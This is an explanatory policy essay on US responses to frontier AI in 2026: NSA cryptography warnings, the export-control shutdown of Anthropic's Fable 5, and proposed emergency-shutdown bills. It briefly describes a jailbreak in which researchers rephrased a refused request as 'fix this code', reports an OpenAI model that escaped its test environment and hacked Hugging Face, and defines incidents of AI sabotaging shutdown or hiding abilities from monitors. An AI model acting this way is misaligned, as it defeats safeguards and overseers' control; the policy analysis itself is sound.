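The government went public on 2 December with two documents that differ in tone. In the first, the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which include the government's classified and military networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency also advised operators to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once.

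The second document was a joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It found that the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to them (quoted in Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies did not name the affected systems. They expected such AI capabilities to spread to criminals and hostile states, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

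The two documents are compatible because they address people with different secrets. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. A military plan that must stay secret for twenty years is at risk from an attack that becomes practical in five, whereas a shopper's card payment has mostly lost its value to a spy by then. The joint wording also does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow. Three days later, the companies said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", which is a little more reassuring than the government's wording.

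Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, was less guarded. He said that AI companies had briefed him and, when asked what the discoveries affected, answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." Cloudflare moved its own deadline for the switch from 2029 to 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic are aiming for the first half of 2027. Faisal notes, however, that nobody has broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Both can be right, because a weakness may make an attack much easier but still impractical.

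The best outside confirmation is from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said publicly that the discovery was new and valid. So the existence of a serious finding does not depend on anonymous sources or the companies' word. No one has disclosed which systems it weakens, by how much, or how long the companies had known about it.

#### The papers that Anthropic did publish

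Many people confused the secret findings with four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November. Those papers deal with lattice problems, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. The main result is a method for attacking some of them with a quantum computer. Anthropic says it beats earlier methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have since said that the secret weaknesses are unrelated to the papers.

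Anthropic handled the lattice results in a more traditional way. It showed drafts to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government, then published the main papers with proofs so that others could check them. The timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* shows that even this short period of confidentiality went badly. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the main paper, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and people can recover the text by guessing until a guess gives the same code. Someone had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning, eleven hours before Anthropic's announcement.

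By then, people had been speculating about broken encryption for days. One critic, Elliot Glazer, blamed the "unnecessary panic" on everyone who had kept the paper secret for weeks. That seems too harsh, since there turned out to be a real and more serious discovery. But informing only a small circle had not stopped the rumours, and the public could not tell which discovery they were about.

#### Should the work have stopped?

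The argument for the NSA's request starts with intelligence officials' fear, reported by VandeHei, that China could steal the research and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The AI companies handle their own security, and CBS News notes that hackers have recently breached them. A stolen attack would be more damaging than most stolen software because spies could use it to read encrypted data they have already stored. Upgrading a bank's encryption next year would protect its future messages but not the copies someone took this year. If the companies are one large computation away from a working attack, as VandeHei's sources suggest, not running that computation would leave no finished attack to steal.

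Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, made the opposing case that same week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause by two American companies would not bind a Chinese one. The companies add that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

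The two sides are closer than the word "pause" suggests. Goldwasser does not ask the companies to publish an attack, and they have no plans to. The dispute is over whether anyone at the companies should keep looking for one. A request to stop this research entirely is hard to defend. The government wants thousands of organisations to replace their cryptography at great expense, and how fast they need to move depends on how serious the weaknesses are, which only further research can establish. A small team with tight security could do that research with much less risk of theft, so if the NSA asked for that, its request was sensible.

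Such a team would still give the NSA early knowledge of flaws in systems that the rest of the world uses. The agency also reads foreign communications, so it has a reason to want those flaws to stay secret and unrepaired. There is no public evidence that it acted on that motive in this case. VandeHei reports that it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected, which is some evidence that it did not. The request had no published terms or end date, and it is legally disputed whether the government could have gone further and classified the companies' findings.

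## The view that the executive must be able to act fast and in confidence

Supporters of the June order and of the NSA's request think officials must be able to stop the spread of a dangerous model or discovery within hours, often without explaining themselves in public. They have made most of their case in social media posts, interviews and one letter, and nobody in government has set it out at length. Some harsh critics of the June order accept part of their argument.

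### What officials and their defenders have said

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, defended the order the day after Commerce issued it, describing it as a way to get a fault repaired. He hoped the government could lift the control quickly, according to LatestLY's *US Govt's Export Controls on Anthropic Tied to Safety Fix* (2026). Anthropic had called the jailbreak minor, and Sacks replied, "That is not what the trusted partner and the USG [US government] believe." He was arguing that a company should not have the last word when it disagrees with the government about a danger.

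In a letter of 12 June, Lutnick raised the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters read the same letter and found no basis given for the restrictions. Both readings are understandable, since Lutnick named a type of user but offered no evidence that any such user had the models or was about to get them.

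Unnamed officials also complained that Anthropic had ignored Executive Order 14409 by releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up its clearinghouse, according to an Axios report cited in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release. The order was voluntary in any case, so Anthropic broke no rule.

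The quiet handling of the cryptography findings has been better received. VandeHei compared the NSA's hidden reviews to "a secret regulatory regime" but called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". He argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff both to attack-test the best models and to handle a sudden encryption crisis.

### The argument in six premises

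Put together from these remarks, with the gaps filled in, the argument has six premises:

1. Some capabilities help attackers within days of becoming available.
2. Nobody can recall model weights or research findings once they are out.
3. Writing a public rule takes months, and passing a statute usually takes longer.
4. A published threshold tells adversaries what to aim for.
5. Only the security agencies have the staff and the secret knowledge to judge the danger.
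6. If officials make a mistake, they can lift a temporary order.

The conclusion is that officials should be free to act first, on private evidence, and leave the general rules for later.

The premise that rulemaking is slow is the easiest to defend. BIS took eighteen months to repeal a rule it had already promised not to enforce. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries about policy made through one-off orders but concedes that rulemaking can't keep up with a technology that moves this fast. Congress also faces obstacles. The podcast host Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House.

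Even a quick legislature would have trouble identifying dangerous AI abilities in advance. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, expects AI to gain abilities that nobody had considered, some with terrifying consequences. A statute that listed dangerous abilities would not cover the unforeseen ones.

### What can be undone

The rest of the argument depends on whether the government wants to control weights, hosted access or research findings.

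Nobody can take back published weights. But a developer that means to publish them normally plans the release well ahead, so officials need early notice more than speed. A public rule requiring a month's warning would give them that. An emergency power would matter mainly if a developer suddenly changed its plans, and it would do little to prevent theft, because thieves would ignore a licensing requirement.

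The government can reverse the release of a hosted model, but it can't undo what people have already done with it. Fable 5 had been public for three days when Lutnick's letter arrived, and within hours nobody could use it. In those three days, a user might have found a flaw in a hospital's software, or saved enough of the model's answers to train an imitation of it (distillation). Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared distillation. The report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

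The case for acting fast on a hosted model therefore depends on how much more harm a user can do per day with that model than with others. An hour's delay could matter a great deal if the model is far ahead of its competitors. If attackers can get the same help from a model that stays online, as Anthropic said in June, there is little reason to hurry.

The premise that officials can lift a temporary order is also most convincing for hosted models. Fable 5 came back the day after Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. But defenders had lost more than two weeks of work with the models, and Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier. In *Fable is Back*, Alberto attributes the extra caution to the government and expects more of it in later models.

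The argument for fast, confidential executive action is strongest for research findings, because nobody can schedule a discovery or make people forget it. A rule written a year earlier could hardly have described the mathematics that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found. Confidentiality gives the owners of vulnerable systems time to replace them. A pause is easy to lift, but the paused team loses time to its foreign rivals.

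### Why keep the threshold secret?

Officials do not seem to have argued in public for keeping the threshold for covered frontier models secret, but there is a reasonable case for it. Suppose a model passes one of the NSA's tests if it can take over, within ten hours, a certain make of controller that opens and closes valves on gas pipelines. If the test were published, a foreign intelligence service would learn that the NSA worries about that controller, and roughly how long a capable model needs to break it. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail on that controller while leaving it excellent at attacking others. The NSA would then have to build a new test.

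These are good reasons to hide the test, but weaker reasons to hide the level of danger it measures. The government could announce that the policy covers any model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the test networks secret. Developers would then have a fair idea of whether their models were covered. Adversaries would learn little, since they already know that such an ability is useful.

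Some developers would still aim just below the line. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people split up their deposits to stay under that figure. Congress made this a crime, and the figure is still public.

### Whose judgement deserves trust?

The premise about expertise is strong for cryptography, which the NSA has worked on for decades. It fits the June order less well, because Commerce acted without an interagency review and Kessler later named CAISI, not the NSA, as the body that evaluated the risk.

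Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, has also read the Amazon report and disagrees with the government, concluding that the experiment should never have triggered an export control. In a response quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she says the Amazon researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Anthropic model, to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

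Sacks asked the public to trust people who knew more about the jailbreak, but Moussouris had read the report and came to the opposite conclusion. Officials may have had other intelligence, perhaps about the China-linked group. If so, Sacks's explanation left out something important, and the public had no way to know that.

thezvi considers the order a blunder but still writes that the White House "absolutely needs" to be able to demand that a model like Fable go offline, if it has a good reason. When officials assert an emergency, thezvi would give them some deference at first and then examine their claims. That seems right. Deference makes sense for the first few days, when nobody else has seen the evidence, and becomes harder to justify once an independent expert has.

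### Keeping the labs in line

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has defended export controls for a different purpose, to keep AI labs in line. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced in October to coordinate AI policy. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI of any kind.) *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) summarises an interview that Michael gave The Information the day after the group's first full meeting.

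The interviewers asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and Michael said they were. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology, and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. To show that the government would act, he said Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

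A voluntary testing scheme needs some consequence for refusing, since developers may well refuse without one. But a penalty for not cooperating needs a different justification from an emergency order. Officials should base an emergency order on the danger a model poses and lift it when the danger passes. If they use restrictions to punish uncooperative companies, they may restrict a fairly harmless model and leave a more dangerous one from a cooperative company alone.

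The government's history with Anthropic gives grounds for this worry. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the two were still in court over this in November. thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* quotes Dean W. Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, who could not tell whether the June order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Michael says he expects to treat Anthropic like any other laboratory in the group's work, and officials who act for good reasons benefit from being able to prove it.

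Michael also believes that the country needs no new AI statute because existing laws are more than sufficient. Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) reports that he bases this view on his own reading and on what Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told him. On 4 November Michael promised that the group would set out the laws and regulations that apply to American AI laboratories "in the next week or two". He wanted the public to have confidence in the companies. In remarks carried by The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he said the alternative was "535 legislators" (the members of Congress) writing a regulation that "could kill the industry".

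In early December there was still no public sign of the list. The nearest thing to it was the Justice Department's 3 December guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI, described in STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The guidance may help a company organise its internal controls, but it does not list the laws that apply to AI laboratories. The Super Intelligence Force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), which means around the start of February 2027. Until the list appears, Michael is asking Congress to hold back in favour of a legal framework he has not yet shown it.

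### Does speed require lasting secrecy?

Critics can accept that officials must sometimes act at short notice and still ask why the reasons should remain private months later. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this way of governing "presidential regulation" and find it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. Hoefer describes how the problem grows as each decision becomes a precedent, until there are enough precedents to work like a rule that nobody deliberately wrote.

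The best reply is that some reasons for secrecy outlast the emergency. If officials acted because an informant told them that a foreign group was using Mythos, revealing that reason a month later could still expose the informant. A jailbreak may keep working on other companies' models after one company has fixed it. Companies may also be less candid if they expect the government to publish what they tell it. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their cryptography findings to the government early, and the findings stayed secret for months.

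That reply justifies withholding evidence, attack methods and the contents of tests. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the existence of an order, the law behind it, its end date, or how a company can contest it.

Secret evidence can also be independently checked. Under American foreign-intelligence law, the attorney general may authorise emergency wiretapping immediately but must apply within seven days to a special court that normally sits in secret. Congress required officials to persuade a judge afterwards even though they also have only hours to act and sources to protect in these cases. A similar arrangement for AI models would barely slow officials down.

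### What the view has to show

Supporters of executive discretion have to show that a slower, public process would have given attackers something they could not already get elsewhere, though they don't have to prove that every order was wise. Anthropic's published tests and Moussouris's account both suggest that this was not true of the June order, and the government has released nothing to rebut them.

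They also need to say what limits the power has. Anthropic argued in June, in a statement quoted by Bloomberg News, that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Sacks could answer that this jailbreak was unusually serious, but he would then have to explain what makes a jailbreak serious enough to justify using the power.

Finally, someone who did not make the decision must be able to examine the secret evidence. This has partly happened with the cryptography findings, which a senior British security official confirmed as new and valid without revealing how they work. No outsider has been able to check the evidence on the models that the administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back in private, because the public does not know which ones they were.

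## The view that Congress should set public rules

Two days before Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wanted mandatory testing similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's for aircraft, along with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

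People who hold this view accept that a government may sometimes have to stop a release, but object that officials did so without a statute setting out when and how they may. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis of the June order plausible but called the letter "standardless", and thinks Congress must supply the standards if the government is going to switch models on and off. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, distrusts the Trump administration far more than Rozenshtein does, but concedes that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without legislation the government is left with improvised uses of export controls and supply-chain designations.

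### How a voluntary scheme binds

Developers are free to ignore the testing framework of Executive Order 14409, but the largest ones probably won't, for reasons the law professor J. Benton Heath explains in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. He draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state can control people by controlling a point in a network they all depend on, such as a payment system. Heath thinks the second Trump administration has made this a general way of governing, in which officials decide who gets access to money, goods or information, and use those decisions to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules, mostly without rulemaking or judges.

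In AI, what matters is control over early access to the best models. The executive order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model to themselves, so Heath believes the government and a developer could keep one within that group indefinitely. The leading developers have staked billions of dollars on their position and want it protected. The order lets them help design the framework, and they can present themselves as the government's responsible partners while smaller competitors try to get in.

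Heath mostly describes what companies gain by joining. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that developers know they risk legal and financial retaliation if they release a model without the government's approval.

This kind of pressure is also harder to challenge than an order. A company can ask a court to overturn an order, but if it agrees to a request, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-5.6, there is no government decision for a court to review.

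### Six demands

Between them, Rozenshtein, Conner and Amodei want six safeguards, and the events of June illustrate the purpose of each. The safeguards are a published standard, an outside assessment, notice with reasons, a time limit, court review and disclosure to Congress.

A published standard makes it harder for officials to treat two equally capable models differently, as they reportedly did in June. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the detailed proposal that accompanied Amodei's essay, would require the responsible agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

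Outside assessment is meant to stop interested parties from deciding what the facts are. In June, most of the evidence came from Amazon, Anthropic and the Commerce Department, which all had a stake in the outcome.

Notice gives a developer a chance to fix a fault before its customers lose the product. A written notice that described the fault and set a deadline would also have made it easy to check Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to act.

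Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", so Anthropic had to persuade him to end it, whereas with an expiry date he would have had to justify continuing it.

Court review guards against retaliation, a real concern given the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that labelling the company a supply-chain risk was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

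Finally, Congress can't object to restrictions it doesn't know about. Conner imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He wants mandatory disclosure, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule a restriction, whichever law the president used to impose it.

### What the developers propose

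Anthropic had previously asked for less. In 2025 and early 2026 it supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety practices. Amodei writes that binding rules would have been premature at the time, because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that Mythos changed this.

The Anthropic framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. An independent evaluator would then examine each developer's conclusions and publish a review.

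The agency could act if a developer skipped this process, chose an evaluator that was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

Anthropic offers several ways to restrain the agency, which lawmakers could combine. One would require it to go to court for any penalty. In an emergency it could impose temporary measures, but these would lapse unless a court upheld them. Another option, "cabined discretion", would forbid the agency to act on its own judgement of the risk. It would have prevented Commerce from restricting Fable 5 based on Amazon's report, because Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, wouldn't qualify as an independent evaluator. This option would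 protect strongly against arbitrary orders, but it would also leave officials unable to act on intelligence about a danger that the evaluator had missed, so a sensible law would need an exception for emergencies.

Amodei went further on 30 November, with new proposals that include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Amodei would let the government temporarily halt a model's development as well as its release.

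Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had already asked in September for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and checks before deployment. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Some critics want much more, including Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who answered that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

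### The two leading bills

Members of the House introduced two bills in July 2026 that would give officials an explicit power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) followed on 23 July, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. That week, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*.

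| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Computing cost over $100 million, from a company earning at least $500 million a year from such systems |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, acting through CISA |
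| How long it lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce; federal district court in Washington once the order is final | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | A report, with no deadline |
| Largest fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

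#### The FRONTIER Act applied to June

To use the FRONTIER Act on 12 June, Lutnick would have needed a preliminary determination that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. It defines "imminent" only as "present or impending" and sets no minimum probability, so a secretary would have a lot of discretion.

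Lutnick could still have shut the model down that evening without warning if he explained in writing why the danger couldn't wait. He would have had to describe the danger in the order and state what would end the restriction. Congress would have received a copy by 15 June. Anthropic would have had until 22 June to request a hearing, at which Commerce would have had to hand over all the information it relied on and show that the evidence supported the order. Lutnick would have needed a full written finding to continue the restriction beyond 27 July.

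The real order lasted only 18 days, and the bill would have achieved less in that time than its sponsors might hope. Under the bill, a court could review a provisional order before a final one exists only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Commerce would have to publish final orders and rescissions, but not provisional orders. Anthropic and Congress would therefore have had the reasons in June, while the public would have had to wait for the rescission. The commerce secretary would also appoint the hearing officer and the under secretary who advises on the order. Judicial review of provisional orders, even within two or three weeks, would fix the most serious of these problems.

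The bill's most valuable provision may be its requirement that federal officials, including the president, use only this procedure to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that bypassed the procedure. However, a secretary could send an export letter that gave a different reason, such as the danger that a foreign army will obtain the model, and a judge would then have to decide what the real reason was. The provision might also cover a quiet request like the one to OpenAI, but a court would settle that only if a developer were willing to sue the government.

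The threshold is another weak point. Officials can raise it above 10^26 operations but can't lower it. Anthropic expects that developers may come to need less computing to train a dangerous model, and proposes a threshold ten times lower. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the new emergency power wouldn't apply to it, and Commerce would have to rely on export law.

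#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about AI systems that escape human control. A covered incident occurs when a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursues a goal its developer and operator did not intend, or unintentionally kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Behaviour during structured testing does not count. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak would therefore not have justified an order, and officials would have had to wait for a covered incident in ordinary use.

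In other respects the power is broader. A coding agent that changed its own permissions without authorisation might meet the definition, even if it did no harm. The government's response must be proportionate, but it has no end date. If the secretary doesn't answer a company's petition within five days, the petition counts as denied. The bill also lets officials use export law instead.

It relies on CISA, an agency in poor condition. The Brennan Center reported in June that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and that the agency had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office. CISA's staff would have to determine, perhaps overnight, whether a model had hidden an ability from its monitors.

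Congress had enacted neither bill by early December. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. The Business Times reports that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made AI safety legislation more likely.

### Would a statute come too late?

Amodei is hardly optimistic about Congress, which he compares to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree that needs a whole day to say hello.

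Congress would have to act quickly only once, to pass the FRONTIER Act. A commerce secretary could then issue an emergency order under it as fast as Lutnick sent his letter. The act's ordinary duties would take longer. Regulators would have 180 days to write minimum requirements, and large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans. Congress can also attach measures to bills it has to pass anyway. In early December, lawmakers were negotiating over whether to add three bills on exports of chips and other technology to the annual defence bill.

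### Can developers game the rules?

Developers can easily get around a public threshold based on computing power. They can stop training just short of it, or find a more efficient method that produces the same abilities with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning towards the total, which closes one loophole but doesn't address more efficient methods.

Developers could also look for a lenient evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, with the industry paying them from a common fund. The FRONTIER Act instead has the largest developers hire an evaluator from a licensed list. Licensing would exclude obvious frauds, and officials could revoke the licence of an evaluator that failed to report a serious weakness. But random assignment is the better idea,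 because an evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

### Who benefits from a licensing law?

Even before the June order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In November, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, similarly argued that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and shut out everyone else.

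The compliance costs in the FRONTIER Act do not support this very well. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would mainly have to publish a report on it and notify officials of serious incidents.

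A bigger worry is that a few laboratories would shape the rules. Large developers would have to follow "widely-accepted" industry practices, which those laboratories largely determine. Heath warns that making the present scheme mandatory would only entrench its insiders. In September a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked senators to let the government, not AI companies, set the standards (ARI published the letter). The FRONTIER Act partly does this by having a Commerce official set minimum requirements through public rulemaking, where small companies and critics can at least object.

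Le Pogam also complained that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about restraining the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam overlooks the restraints in Anthropic's June framework but describes the danger fairly. The official who would issue orders under the FRONTIER Act holds the same post as the one who sent the June letter. That official could restrict a model's development and its use by Americans, neither of which export law was designed to control. An administration that wanted to punish a company would have more power to do so.

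The bill could also do too little. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, and its sponsors are targeting the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic supported. State attorneys general could still enforce some of the federal duties in court, but they couldn't issue an emergency order if the commerce secretary chose to ignore a danger. Anthropic opposes displacing state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

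Officials have already used export law to take a model offline, with no expiry date and little explanation. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the problem Conner describes worse, because it adds another power and leaves the existing one untouched. The FRONTIER Act is better because it gives officials more power but also limits how they may use it, though it needs earlier court review and a lower threshold.

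## The view that restricting models does more harm than good

Even under the FRONTIER Act, an official could take a model away from everyone who uses it. Some critics of the June order think officials should very rarely do that, even under a good law, because it usually causes more harm than it prevents. Few of them oppose all rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, would regulate AI at home but keep American models open to the world.

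### Customers who want a model nobody can switch off

The commercial argument is that restrictions make foreign customers less willing to rely on American models. Since June, a bank in Frankfurt choosing a customer service model knows that the US government can cut off a hosted American model in an evening. It may prefer a somewhat weaker model that it can download and run itself, and many of the best of those are Chinese. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the order undercut the administration's policy of getting other countries to build on American AI.

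Rival developers saw a chance to win customers. On 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could run it regardless of borders. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser count both launches as responses to American policy. Models take too long to train for either to have been built in response to the order, so it explains at most the timing and the slogans. The slogans still show that the sellers thought their customers were worried about export controls.

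#### The OpenRouter figures

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter counts traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of that traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage "among the top models" in 2026.

The June order can't have caused this, because Aigazine, a website about AI, had the 61% figure by mid-April. On 2 June the investor Tunguz put open-weight models from all countries at 69.1% of the traffic he could classify as open or closed. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts the Chinese share in July at over half. These figures count different things, so they don't form a trend, but none of them points to a jump after 12 June. What is counted makes a large difference. For April, the Manhattan Institute's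 *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* gives Chinese laboratories a little over 45% of weekly volume, well below the 61% figure.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, estimates that OpenRouter carries only 1–2% of the world's tokens and leans towards open models. A company that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy access directly from the developer. Dataconomy reports that programming made up more than half of OpenRouter's traffic by the end of 2025, and that free promotions had inflated the token count of one popular Chinese model.

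Token share is also a poor measure of revenue. According to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), the most expensive companies charge 10 to 30 times more per token. If Chinese models handled 61% of tokens and the other 39% cost ten times as much per token, Chinese models would account for about 14% of revenue.

The figures show that many programmers will use Chinese models when they can switch easily. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the main reason is price. Any company with servers can host an open-weight model, and competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. A promise from the US government never to cut anyone off would not make American models cheaper.

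#### What June cost Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts show no sign that the shutdown drove customers away in large numbers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the quarter that included the shutdown and $16.96 billion in the next, a rise of 47%. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that growth slowed from the previous quarter, when revenue more than doubled. The June shutdown may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may many other things.

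These totals are too coarse to settle the matter. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that three days is too short for customers to come to depend on a product. *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), from the Dutch outlet IO+, also expected little immediate damage in Europe and considered the warning more important.

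For the same reason, the healthy accounts don't refute the commercial argument. A large company may take a year or more to change suppliers, and one 18-day shutdown that ended well might not make it start, though a second or third could. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation. But companies selling shares list nearly every risk they can think of, and the article gives no figure for sales lost in June.

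Fortune (2026) raised a different commercial concern, that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. Any such hesitation was mild at Anthropic, which released Fable 5.1 to the public two months after the order ended.

#### Chinese supply has its own risks

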